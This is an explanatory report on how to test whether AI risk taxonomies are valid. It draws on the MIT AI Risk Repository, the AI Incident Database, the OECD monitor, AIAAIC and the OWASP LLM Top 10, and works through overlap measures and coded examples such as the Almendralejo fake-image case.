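# How to test whether an AI risk taxonomy is valid

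## What AI risk taxonomies and incident databases are

An AI risk taxonomy is a set of defined categories for the ways AI can do harm, with rules for assigning cases to them.

 

Companies use these lists to plan for what might go wrong with a product, auditors use them as checklists, and researchers use them to count how often each kind of problem occurs. There are many lists, and the same term can have different meanings in each. In one, a "privacy" risk is a model leaking personal details from its training data, while in another it is government surveillance.

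To build the MIT AI Risk Repository, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and developed two taxonomies to sort them. They have not formally studied whether independent users can reliably place new risks in the categories, and they recommend such a study with coders from outside the author team.

The MIT team checked its categories as it worked, adapting two older taxonomies until the result could classify every relevant risk in the collection. But this tested the categories on the same data that had shaped them, so the 1,725 entries don't show whether someone outside the team would give a new case the same label. The team has since begun to address that question. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on real incident reports.

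### The basic terms

One crash can illustrate the main terms. In March 2026, a delivery robot made by Serve Robotics reportedly ran into a Chicago bus shelter after failing to detect the glass. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists it as Incident 1567.

The robot's inability to detect glass is a hazard, meaning a possible source of harm, and it would exist even if the robot had never crashed. Any damage to the bus shelter is the harm. Slattery and colleagues, following the Society for Risk Analysis, define AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. The chance that such robots will hit glass is therefore a risk, even for a fleet that has never hit any. The crash itself is an incident, a reported event in which an AI system is implicated in harm or near harm.

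Suppose someone has to classify the crash. The person or language model that does this is called a coder. The coder asks a fixed question, such as "What kind of harm was it?", and chooses from a fixed set of answers, such as property damage, injury or financial loss. The question and its answers together are a facet, and each answer is a category. "Who or what caused it?" would be another facet, and a harder one to code. If the company sent the robot out without testing it on glass, the facts of the crash don't determine whether the AI or people caused it. Coders decide such cases using a codebook, which is a written set of definitions, examples and decision rules.

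### Three incident databases

Risks come from documents in which people imagine or argue what could happen, while incident databases record what reportedly did happen and so supply real cases for testing a taxonomy. Three databases matter most here, and their operators include quite different things.

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide what to include. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for the editors, which are whether there is a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether the system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate.

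The editors exclude events in which AI played no part in the harm. If a company's AI program exposes employee data through ordinary bad access controls, they leave it out, because AI was the program's purpose but didn't contribute to the leak. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. The editors class a paper that demonstrates a theoretical attack separately, as an "issue". Ten news stories about one crash and the lawsuit that follows all count as one incident.

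By the end of July 2026, incident numbers in the AI Incident Database (AIID) had reached 1618, with 148 incidents added in the preceding three months. The number of live records may be slightly lower because editors retire duplicates. *Defining an “AI Incident”* describes the database's admission criteria as adaptive, with a rule set that grows over time, so records from different years may not have met quite the same criteria.

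The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, relies on automation instead for the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which its expert group on AI incidents develops. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups press articles into events, and language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day. A small model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles.

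The OECD defines an incident as an event in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It uses "hazard" in its own sense, for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. This category is broad in practice. On 2 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed as a hazard a set of interviews in which Elon Musk warned that AI might cause human extinction, with "Physical (death)" as the harm type. By contrast, Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors to leave out forecasts and speculative scenarios.

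That difference explains part of the gap in size. The OECD counted about 19,660 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was dated 5 December 2026, roughly twelve times the AIID's highest number, but this doesn't mean there was twelve times as much harm.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) runs the third database, which it describes as an independent, open, public interest initiative. The database accepts controversies as well as incidents, and they can involve algorithms or automated systems that few people would call AI. On its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC says it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system seems to have contributed to a backlash. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) report in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of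 AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that the repository contained more than 1,500 incidents and issues, based on an estimated 10,000 or more media, research, legal and other reports.

All three depend largely on public information. The OECD monitor currently uses only news, though the OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Atherton and McGregor warn that the AIID probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting, and may underrepresent harms inside private organisations. Public sourcing also limits what a coder can know about each case. Newspapers usually report what a system was for and who was hurt, but seldom why the software failed, because outsiders rarely find out.

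### Six taxonomies

The MIT repository's Causal Taxonomy has three facets. Entity records whether people or an AI system caused the risk. Intent records whether the outcome was expected (intentional) or not (unintentional). Timing records whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Coders choose exactly one answer per facet, and each facet has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. They would probably classify the bus shelter crash as AI, unintentional and after deployment.

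The Domain Taxonomy, from the same authors, has seven domains, such as misinformation or privacy and security, which divide into 24 subdomains. The crash fits the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness", in the domain for safety failures and limitations. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* still gives 23 subdomains, so labels on that site may not follow the 2026 paper's list. The site's MIT labels also came from an automatic process, not human coders.

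The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, sorts incidents by harm. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* separates tangible harm, such as injury or property damage, from intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly, such as a violation of privacy. It counts an event as AI harm only if an entity experienced harm and that harm is directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators classify every incident independently before peer review. This process is labour-intensive, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted 214 incidents with CSET labels.

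Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed the GMF (goals, methods and failures) taxonomy to record what a system was for, how its makers built it and what went wrong technically. Annotators mark each label "known" or "potential" and can add new labels when needed. In the first 41 incidents, just over half of the labels were "potential". Annotators gave an average of 1.2 goals and 3.78 failure causes per incident, roughly as one would expect when the press covers a system's purpose better than its defects.

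The 2024 version of AIAAIC's harm taxonomy has nine broad types and 69 specific harms. Abercrombie and colleagues wrote it for the general public as well as specialists. More than 25 volunteers labelled entries from AIAAIC's repository, compared their answers and rewrote definitions where the answers differed.

The OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers. The 2025 edition names ten risks in software built on language models, including prompt injection, in which crafted text hijacks the model's behaviour. The list does not cover the delivery robot and was not intended to.

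Some of this variety is harmless. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that GMF and the MIT Causal Taxonomy classify why something happened, while CSET's and the MIT Domain Taxonomy classify the harm, so one database can use several at once. The AIID does this, assuming that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. But that assumption doesn't separate people who differ because they are asking different questions from people who differ because they are asking the same question with a badly written category.

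Measuring how often coders agree would help to tell these apart, but none of the AI Incident Database's criteria for accepting a taxonomy calls for it. The database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) asks for definitions clear enough to resolve disputes and strongly prefers peer review or academic validation.

### Six tests

A taxonomy can fail in at least six ways, and there is a test for each. A taxonomy that passes one test may still fail another.

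The most basic test is whether each facet sorts cases by one clear principle. A facet can pass this test and still have overlapping categories. The OECD monitor's facet for affected stakeholders sorts cases by who was harmed, yet when faked photographs of the South Korean actors Ji Chang-wook and Kim Ji-won spread online, the monitor's entry listed both "Workers" and "Women". The OECD allows several labels per case, but anyone who needed just one would have no clear way to choose.

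Mutual exclusivity requires that no case fit more than one category within the same facet. Categories can meet this requirement and still miss most of the field. For example, "robotaxi" and "delivery robot" don't overlap, but neither covers chatbots.

A taxonomy is exhaustive if every case in scope fits some informative category. The category must be informative because adding "Other" would make any list complete. A taxonomy with more than one facet may be complete but still redundant. Suppose a codebook has one facet for who caused the harm and another for whether the harm was intended, plus a rule that AI systems cannot intend anything. Each facet might be complete, but for every harm caused by an AI system, the second would add no information to the first.

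Facet independence means that no definition or coding rule makes the answer on one facet determine the answer on another. A careful reader can check this from the codebook alone, without looking at any cases, so the check provides little evidence of how well the facets work in use. For example, even if the definitions of "intentional" and "unintentional" have no logical flaws, two coders may disagree about a news story that doesn't mention what anyone intended.

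People, or language models in their place, have to try out the taxonomy on real cases. Inter-coder reliability is the degree to which coders working separately assign the same labels to the same cases. Most people probably have this test in mind when they ask whether a taxonomy works, but it can mislead. If a codebook told coders to file every chatbot incident under "misinformation", they would agree almost perfectly, but many cases in the category would have nothing to do with false information.

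The last test is whether the labels support correct conclusions. Part of this is construct validity, the degree to which a category captures what it is named for, and the chatbot rule fails on that point. But people can also draw wrong conclusions from accurate labels. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 puts 25 new incidents under political and civic influence operations, and 14 of those concern Kosovo, judging by their titles. Even if coders all agreed on the label and it was right every time, it would be a mistake to conclude that Kosovo has more of these operations than other countries, because Atherton had noticed some reports about the election there and gone back through the local press for more.

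## Checking what is being sorted and by what principle

Readers can check a taxonomy's sorting principle before coding any incidents, because they need only the published categories and their definitions. They first identify the taxonomy's purpose, the unit it sorts and the question its categories answer. If the designers didn't state one of these, readers have to infer it from the categories, and difficulty doing so is a warning sign.

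A taxonomy's unit is the kind of thing it sorts. It could be a hazard, a cause, a harm, an event or a system, and one incident can contain all five. For the Chicago bus shelter crash, "delivery robot", "poor perception", "collision", "property damage" and "inadequate testing" could all be correct labels, because they answer different questions. But a coder who had to pick one from a single list would have to guess which question the designer had in mind.

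The right unit depends on the purpose. Carveth Read's textbook *Logic Deductive and Inductive* illustrates this with plants. Gardeners are usually content with trees, shrubs, flowers, grasses and weeds, while a botanist separates gymnosperms from angiosperms, and neither is wrong. Similarly, an insurer estimating payouts would want incidents sorted by harm, and an engineer deciding what to repair would want them sorted by fault.

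### Rules from logic and librarianship

Logicians worked out rules for division, the splitting of a class into subclasses, long before anyone classified AI incidents. Frické's *Logical division* describes it as a central topic of logic until about 1920. In Stock's nineteenth-century textbook *Deductive Logic*, the two main rules are that a division must follow a single principle and that the subclasses together must match the original class exactly. The first rule implies that the subclasses exclude one another. The second implies that every subclass belongs to the original class, so mules and donkeys should not be listed as kinds of horse.

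Isaac Watts, an eighteenth-century writer on logic, gave an example of a bad division: men into the rich, the poor, the learned and the tall. A tall, rich scholar belongs in three of these groups. Watts also thought it ridiculous to divide animals into birds, bears and oysters. That list mixes levels of detail, since bears and oysters are much narrower kinds than birds. An AI taxonomy that put "prompt injection" beside "security problems" would make the same mistake.

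Stock warns that classes can exclude each other even when they are based on different principles. A taxonomy can therefore do well on a test for overlap and still mix principles. Suppose someone divides triangles into scalene, isosceles and equiangular, with "isosceles" meaning exactly two equal sides. No triangle fits two of these classes, yet the first two depend on sides and the third depends on angles. The classes stay separate only because a triangle with equal angles always has equal sides. Nothing guarantees that categories of AI incidents will stay separate in this way. "Chatbot" and "physical injury" might not overlap in a database's first hundred incidents, but they will overlap if a chatbot's medical advice later injures someone.

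The Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan, whose *Prolegomena to Library Classification* first appeared in 1937, turned similar rules into a set of canons. Some require the classes in an array, meaning a set of sibling classes, to be exclusive and exhaustive. Others require the characteristic that separates the siblings to distinguish some items from others, be relevant to the classifier's purpose, be ascertainable, and stay fixed for as long as the purpose does. Ascertainability is probably the hardest requirement for an AI taxonomy to meet. For example, "Did the developer know about the fault?" is a single clear question, but a classifier can rarely answer it from newspaper reports.

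In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) describe an ideal classification in nearly the same terms, with consistent principles, mutually exclusive categories and complete coverage. They say that no working system they have looked at meets these requirements, and "we doubt that any ever could". One of their main examples is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which health authorities use to record illnesses and causes of death. It follows at least four principles, which are not mutually exclusive. For that reason, many people have called it a nomenclature, meaning only an agreed set of names that need not follow any system. Still, the ICD has lasted for more than a century, so mixing principles doesn't always make a classification unusable.

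### Choosing a principle on purpose

Taxonomy designers often say little about how they arrived at their categories. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business, and classed 30 of them as not identifying the method used. They proposed a method of their own, which starts from a formal definition:

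T = {D₁, …, Dₙ}, where each Dᵢ is a set of at least two categories

Here T is the taxonomy and each D is a dimension, which this report calls a facet. Every object must have exactly one category from each facet. The MIT Causal Taxonomy has this form, with three facets of three categories each, giving 27 possible combinations.

Before choosing any categories, the designer picks a "meta-characteristic", one broad property from which all the categories have to follow. The choice depends on the taxonomy's purpose. Sorting computers by processing power leads to categories based on memory and processor speed, while sorting them by how people use them leads to categories based on the interface and the number of programs that can run at once. Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, wrote their meta-characteristic as a question, "What is the user asking of the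 AI system?", and used it to analyse 1,193 conversations with chatbots. They left topics, emotional tone and possible harms to separate layers of analysis. Requests to write a scam email and a wedding speech would presumably both count as requests for content, and another layer would record the difference.

The designer then works in rounds, sometimes starting from cases and sometimes from concepts, until the taxonomy meets ending conditions chosen in advance. The basic condition is that the taxonomy fits the formal definition. Nickerson and colleagues list eight other objective conditions. For instance, the designer must have examined all the objects or a representative sample, every category must contain at least one object, and the last round must not have added, merged or split any categories. The five subjective conditions are that the taxonomy is concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible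 and explanatory.

Nickerson and colleagues admit that they sometimes identify the meta-characteristic only partway through building a taxonomy, when they ask what theme their categories share. A reader can ask the same question about a finished taxonomy. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) extends the method so that designers first specify the phenomenon, the intended users and the purpose. Readers can answer the question more easily when designers report these details.

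Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen combined the quality criteria in earlier work into seven attributes. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2025) lists them as comprehensiveness, robustness, conciseness, extensibility, explanatory power, mutual exclusiveness and reliability. Five of these match the subjective conditions above. A reader can judge some of the seven from the text alone. Conciseness can be judged mostly by counting. Robustness is how clearly the categories represent different ideas, and Wullschleger and colleagues argue that it depends only on the concepts, not on the application. They estimate it by checking whether concepts with similar descriptions are also close together in the taxonomy.

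Extensibility can also be judged on paper, but a high score can be a bad sign, because a list with no principle is very easy to extend by adding any new worry at the bottom. Mutual exclusiveness can be judged only partly on paper. Two definitions may plainly overlap, but if they don't, cases are needed to show whether the categories overlap in practice. Testing comprehensiveness also takes a sample of cases, testing reliability takes several coders, and testing explanatory power takes users who can say whether a label was informative. Nickerson and colleagues could offer no sufficient condition for overall usefulness except that other people use the taxonomy, which they concede is tautological.

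### Running the check on the MIT Domain Taxonomy

The check itself takes four steps:

1. Write a sentence each on the taxonomy's purpose, its users and its unit.
2. For every category, write the question that its definition answers. Use the definition because a name can mislead.
3. Group the categories by question.
4. Flag any set of sibling categories that answers more than one question.

The last step concerns sibling categories because a taxonomy may reasonably change its principle from one level to the next. *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops* (Eckert and Kautz, 2026) sorts beginner programmers' difficulties by control structure, then by what the student fails to understand about it, and then by how the student misunderstands it. Each level has its own question, so nobody has to choose between answers to different questions.

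The question in step 2 needs to be specific enough that the coder knows which facts to look for. A vague enough question will fit any list. For example, "What are they like?" would cover Watts's rich, poor, learned and tall men.

For the MIT Domain Taxonomy, the purpose is a common frame of reference, and the intended users include researchers, auditors, policymakers and companies. The unit is less clear. Slattery and colleagues write in their summary that the taxonomy classifies risks by their effects, but elsewhere they describe it as a catalogue of hazards and harms, and a hazard isn't an effect. The definitions of the 24 subdomains fall into roughly these groups:

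| Question the definition answers | Subdomains (names shortened) |
|---|---|
| What happens to people, society or the environment? | Unfair discrimination; exposure to toxic content; compromise of privacy; pollution of the information ecosystem; loss of human agency; power centralization; increased inequality; devaluation of human effort; environmental harm |
| What is the system like, or what does it do wrong? | Unequal performance across groups; security vulnerabilities and attacks; false or misleading information; AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; multi-agent risks |
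| Who misuses the system, and for what? | Disinformation, surveillance and influence; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and manipulation |
| What condition among companies or governments makes harm more likely? | Competitive dynamics; governance failure |
| How do users treat the system? | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| Whose interests are at stake? | AI welfare and rights |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, the definition of "unequal performance across groups" mentions both a system whose accuracy depends on group membership and the unequal outcomes that follow, so that entry could go in either of the top two rows. But moving a few entries wouldn't change the result. The taxonomy would still sort "Malicious actors & misuse" by actor, "unfair discrimination" by effect, "lack of capability or robustness" by a property of the system, and "governance failure"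 by the condition of institutions. Sidhu and colleagues call the taxonomy harm-oriented, but by this count only nine of the 24 subdomains name an effect.

The mixture occurs both across the seven domains and within some of them. For example, the domain for socioeconomic and environmental harm lists increased inequality, which is a harm, alongside governance failure, which could contribute to nearly every other risk on the list.

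Suppose an employer's screening software rejects older applicants who are as well qualified as younger ones. The software is less accurate for older people, nobody at the company can explain its scores, and the government has no rules for such software. The case fits "unfair discrimination", "unequal performance across groups", "lack of transparency" and "governance failure". All four labels are true, but they describe different things, namely the harm, the software's accuracy, its opacity and the lack of regulation. A coder who has to choose one label must therefore decide which of these to classify.

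Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the domains overlap, giving the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could belong under either "Misinformation" or "Malicious actors & misuse". They assigned each such risk to the single most relevant category. But "most relevant" doesn't specify which question coders should ask first, so two careful coders could reasonably choose different categories.

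How the team built the taxonomy helps explain the mixture. They started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, which already listed malicious uses alongside discrimination and misinformation. Many risks in their collection didn't fit, such as system failures, security attacks and competition between developers. The team's rule was to stop once every relevant risk had a place. This rule is good for finding gaps, but it can't detect a mixed principle. If anything, it encourages one, because adding a heading is often the easiest way to place a risk that doesn't fit.

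The team noticed that earlier frameworks tended to cover either how risks arise or what harm results, so they built two taxonomies instead of forcing both into one. The Causal Taxonomy does well on this check because each of its facets covers a single question. The Domain Taxonomy was supposed to hold the outcomes, but it also contains quite a few causes.

This probably caused fewer problems in the repository than it would in an incident database, because the two classify different things. The MIT team coded risks as the source documents presented them, and a document often describes only one aspect of a risk, such as a lack of transparency. An incident has an actor, a fault and an effect together. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether taxonomies designed for possible risks can be adapted to past incidents.

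### When a mixed principle is defensible

Bowker and Star give practical reasons for departing from the ideal. A library may keep bestsellers on a separate shelf and lock up rare books without reclassifying any of them. The shelving then follows several principles, which probably helps readers.

The Domain Taxonomy is defensible as an index of topics. A policymaker can find what people have written about governance failure under that heading. Slattery and colleagues also recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. Someone working through a checklist reads every item, so overlap causes only some repetition, but a missing item could mean that nobody considers a serious risk. A mixed list may therefore even be better than a pure one for this purpose.

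The defence is much weaker when each case gets one label and someone then counts the labels. Suppose an analyst finds more incidents under "lack of robustness" than under "unfair discrimination" and concludes that discrimination is the smaller problem. Some of the robustness failures may have been discriminatory, and the coder may have recorded the fault instead of the effect. No real classification is perfect, but the ICD at least has written rules for choosing one underlying cause when a death certificate lists several. A designer who sorts by more than one principle should likewise be able to say what this gains and what coders should do with a case that fits two categories.

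The AI Incident Database assumes that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, which supports variety between taxonomies. One taxonomy can record that the Chicago crash damaged property and another that the robot failed to detect glass, without contradiction. Sidhu and colleagues contrast this with definitions of "incident", which must eventually be reconciled because they determine legal obligations. But under the database's policy, a new taxonomy should not substantially duplicate an existing one, and its categories should ideally map to those of other major taxonomies.

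When two coders choose different labels from the same list, it helps to ask each of them which question they were answering. If one was describing the harm and the other the fault, both may be right, and the taxonomy needs either two facets or a rule about which question takes priority. If both were describing the harm, the problem is in the definitions, the evidence or the coding, and using several taxonomies won't fix it.

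Even a taxonomy with clear names and a sound structure may divide real cases badly. Chellingi, G and Bagal (2026), in *From Plausible Hierarchies to Useful Taxonomies*, compared six taxonomies of customer feedback, including four that an AI coding agent had generated. All six did well when a language model checked names, descriptions, parent categories and siblings separately. But between a third and three quarters of the actual customer comments fell under more than one top-level category in the generated taxonomies, compared with about a fifth in the two that companies were already using. That comparison favours the companies' taxonomies, because the process that produced them included similar structural checks. However, two taxonomies that the same agent had generated from the same data also differed by 27 percentage points on the team's measure of this overlap, although they had scored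 about equally on the checks of names and structure.

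## Testing whether categories exclude one another

A coder may give a case two labels for three reasons, which all look the same in the recorded data. The definitions may overlap, so that a single harm satisfies both. Only this reason is a fault of the taxonomy. The incident may also contain several harms, each with its own category, or the coder may not know which label is right and choose both to be safe.

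The Chicago delivery robot illustrates the difference. Suppose a codebook has the categories "property damage" and "damage to public infrastructure". A broken bus shelter fits both, so the definitions overlap. If the robot had also knocked someone over, a coder would add "injury" for that separate harm, and nothing would be wrong with the categories. If a reporter wrote only that the robot hit the shelter, a coder might hesitate between "property damage" and "no harm" because they wouldn't know whether anything broke.

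### Telling the explanations apart

It helps to code harm events instead of whole incidents. A harm event is one harm to one person or group, resulting from one act. Someone lists the harm events in each incident before coding starts, and every coder labels the same list. Otherwise, coders who divide an incident differently would seem to disagree about the categories. Two labels on different events mean that the incident contained several harms, while two labels on the same event mean that either the definitions overlap or the coder was unsure.

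Coders can tell overlap between categories from doubt about which one applies, as long as the codebook lets them record "both apply" and "one of these, but I can't tell which" as different answers. To choose between those answers, they can ask whether more facts would settle the matter. For example, a photograph of a bus shelter would show whether its glass broke, but whether the shelter is property or infrastructure depends on the definitions.

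Some taxonomies let annotators mark doubt, but the mark may be about whether a harm happened rather than which category it belongs to. In AIAAIC's taxonomy, Abercrombie and colleagues have annotators mark each harm "actual" if the sources explicitly state that it happened, or "potential" if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely. An annotator could be certain that a leak would be a privacy harm and still mark it "potential" because nobody has confirmed the leak.

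### Measuring the overlap

Coders label each event with every category that applies. The analyst sets aside the labels that coders marked as doubtful and builds a separate co-assignment table for each coder, which counts how often each pair of categories appears on the same event. If the analyst pooled the coders' labels, an event that one coder put only in A and another put only in B would look like an overlap.

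This invented table shows how one coder labelled 50 cases using three categories, where each case is one harm event. The diagonal cells give the number of cases in each category, and the other cells give the number of cases with both the row and column labels.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 15 | 2 |
| B | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 17 |

The simplest measure is the share of cases with more than one label. Here that is 17 out of 50, or 34%. The analyst then calculates two measures for each pair of categories:

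Jaccard overlap = cases in both ÷ cases in either

Conditional share of B in A = cases in both ÷ cases in B

Category A has 30 cases and category B has 20, with 15 in both, so 30 + 20 − 15 = 35 cases are in at least one category and the Jaccard overlap is 15/35 = 0.43. An overlap of 0 would mean that the categories share no cases, and 1 would mean that they share all of them. The conditional shares differ by direction, since 15/20 = 75% of the cases in B are also in A, but only 15/30 = 50% of the cases in A are also in B. This suggests that B may be close to a special case of A, as "fraud" might be of "financial loss".

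Calculating all three is worthwhile because each can mislead. The 34% doesn't show which categories are responsible. The Jaccard overlap can be tiny even when one category lies wholly inside another. If A had 300 cases and B had 20, all of them also in A, the overlap would be 20/300 = 0.07, while the conditional share of B in A would be 100%. Conditional shares are often based on few cases. With 20 cases in B, the 95% confidence interval around the 75% runs from about 53% to 89%.

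Two broad categories will also overlap fairly often by chance. If the coder had assigned A and B independently, at the same rates, we would expect them to share 30 × 20 ÷ 50 = 12 cases, which isn't far below the observed 15. So the table provides little evidence that A and B are specially connected. But the 15 shared cases still count against a taxonomy whose categories are supposed to exclude one another, because such categories should share none.

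I know of no cut-off that would separate acceptable overlap from unacceptable overlap.

 The analyst therefore has to read the shared cases, and 15 is few enough to read in an afternoon.

These tests don't work on data from coders who had to choose exactly one label. That rule makes every off-diagonal cell zero, even if the definitions are identical. The MIT Causal Taxonomy is exclusive partly because its coding rule puts mixed cases under "other". With single-label data, the best substitute is to count how often one coder chose A where another chose B. But those counts include plain mistakes as well as disagreements caused by overlapping definitions.

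Comparing the wording of the definitions, as Wullschleger and colleagues do, can at most suggest which pairs of categories to examine first. It can't replace coding either, because two categories can have similar definitions without sharing any cases. For example, "robotaxi" and "delivery robot" would have similar descriptions even if no vehicle were both.

### A worked example: the Almendralejo images

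In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into synthetic nude images, which spread through messaging groups. Police had received 11 complaints when The Star published *Spain probes AI generated fake nudes of minors* (2023). *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to illustrate its coding of 1,331 AI incidents involving children.

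The incident also involved attempted extortion. *Outcry in Spain as artificial intelligence used to create fake naked images* (Guy) reports one mother's account that a boy asked her daughter for money and, when the girl refused, sent her a fake nude image of herself. In The Star's version, the alleged creators demanded money in return for not distributing the images. The incident therefore contains at least three harm events: making the images, sharing them and demanding money.

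Three subdomains of the MIT Domain Taxonomy could apply. "Exposure to toxic content" covers AI that exposes users to harmful or inappropriate material, such as child sexual abuse material. "Compromise of privacy" covers AI that leaks personal data or infers private information without consent. "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" covers using AI to gain a personal advantage over others, such as by blackmail or "creating humiliating or sexual imagery".

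| Harm event | Toxic content | Privacy | Fraud and manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the images | Arguable: the material matches an example, but the girls were not users of the app | Arguable: the students used the photographs without consent, but the app invented the bodies | Yes: the definition lists sexual imagery |
| Sharing the images | Arguable: classmates saw the material, but other students sent it | Arguable: the students shared the images without consent | Probably: the humiliation depends on other people seeing them |
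| Demanding money | No | No | Yes: the definition lists blackmail |

Splitting the incident helps with the demand for money, which fits only one subdomain, but doesn't help much with the images. A coder who goes by the examples would put the making of the images under both "toxic content" and "fraud and manipulation", because sexual material appears in both definitions. A coder who goes by the opening words might use neither, because the girls weren't users of the app and some of the students may not have wanted any advantage over them. More facts about the students' motives could settle whether they wanted an advantage, but the definitions would still be at fault for not specifying whether coders should go by the examples or the opening words.

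The privacy label is harder to judge, and a coder could reasonably doubt whether it applies because of the subdomain's wording. Its full title refers to "correctly inferring sensitive information", but the app made up the girls' bodies. The faces were real, though, and the OECD's *Spain Fines Minors for AI-Generated Sexual Images of Adolescents* (2025) records that the Spanish Data Protection Agency fined those responsible, so the images fell under data protection law. But the law can be broader than the subdomain, and the fine doesn't show that the MIT team meant to include fabricated images.

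Other coders have handled the case differently. The OECD monitor lists psychological harm, reputational harm and harm to human or fundamental rights. In the AI Incident Database, a machine assigned *Incident 610* only one MIT subdomain, fraud and manipulation, even though the description on the same page mentions privacy concerns. The database's entries for a similar case in Valencia and for one in Palma de Mallorca have the same label. The label is defensible each time, but someone who searched the database for privacy incidents would miss all three.

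### The OWASP study

The largest test of this kind on a security list shows how hard it is to tell overlapping categories from coding errors when each incident gets only one label. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) collected 7,714 incidents and labelled 6,639 of them, 6,297 from public databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC. They used 20 entries: the ten risks on the 2025 list, six new candidates and four narrower risks that the working group had folded into broader ones. Lambros and Wilson both help lead the OWASP project, but the study isn't an official OWASP document.

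Three language models, Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, classified each incident separately. Each model had to assign the incident to one entry or mark it as out of scope. Lambros and Wilson checked 323 of the labels by hand, all on vulnerability reports, and a single reviewer judged 1,200 incidents. They used these checks to estimate each entry's precision, which is the share of incidents filed under it that belong there.

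Precision was 93% for prompt injection and for supply-chain risks, but only 13% for "vector and embedding weaknesses", which covers attacks on the numerical representations many AI systems use to look up documents. Three other entries were below 50%. One of these scored 33%, but that figure depended on a single check and means almost nothing.

Lambros and Wilson attribute the variation to how cleanly each definition separates an entry from its neighbours. Their own explanations suggest that the low scores have different causes:

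- The models confused vector and embedding weaknesses with data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. Lambros and Wilson consider the two related but distinct. If so, this is mostly classifier error.
- "Hidden context exposure", at 31%, means revealing instructions that the system was supposed to keep from users. The models often couldn't separate it from prompt injection. Many real incidents involve both, because attackers expose the hidden instructions in order to write a better injection. Coders could label those two steps as separate events. But when a single crafted prompt makes the system reveal its instructions, the prompt is the method and the exposure is the result, so both labels fit one event.
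- "Cross-modal safety bypass", at 44%, covers attacks through images, video or audio. A deepfake video that spreads political falsehoods fits this entry, but it also fits "misinformation" and "weaponized LLM abuse". One label describes the medium, another the content and another the use. Better classifiers wouldn't remove this overlap, and Lambros and Wilson rightly call it a property of the categories.

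Precision alone can't show which of these causes is responsible, because it falls whenever a model misfiles an incident, even if no second entry is involved. According to Lambros and Wilson, the base classifier behind their incident ranking filed every incident under some entry, including the roughly 38% of the 1,200 that belonged under none.

The human check also has limits. The reviewer first labelled each incident without seeing the models' votes, and these labels differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the votes, the reviewer overrode the consensus on 553 of the 1,200 incidents, or 46%. If both figures cover the whole set, the reviewer must have switched to the models' label in at least 347 cases. The votes may have revealed something the reviewer had missed, or the reviewer may have been unsure and deferred to them. A second reviewer would help to show whether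 the problem is the categories or one person's reading of them.

One way to try to rule out classifier error is to test better models. Lambros and Wilson had four models relabel the evaluation set. The best reached a balanced accuracy (the average share of cases found in each class) of 0.744, below the original classifier's 0.863. But three of the four had also supplied the original votes, so the result gives little evidence of how a much stronger model would do.

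Lambros and Wilson also classified 46 incidents that another OWASP group had curated separately, and reproduced only 26% of the label assignments. They treat this as modest corroboration, but it looks more like a warning, although the set is small and its incidents involve AI agents, which differ from most of the main collection. We can't tell from this figure whether the definitions overlap, the models made mistakes or the two groups read the incidents differently.

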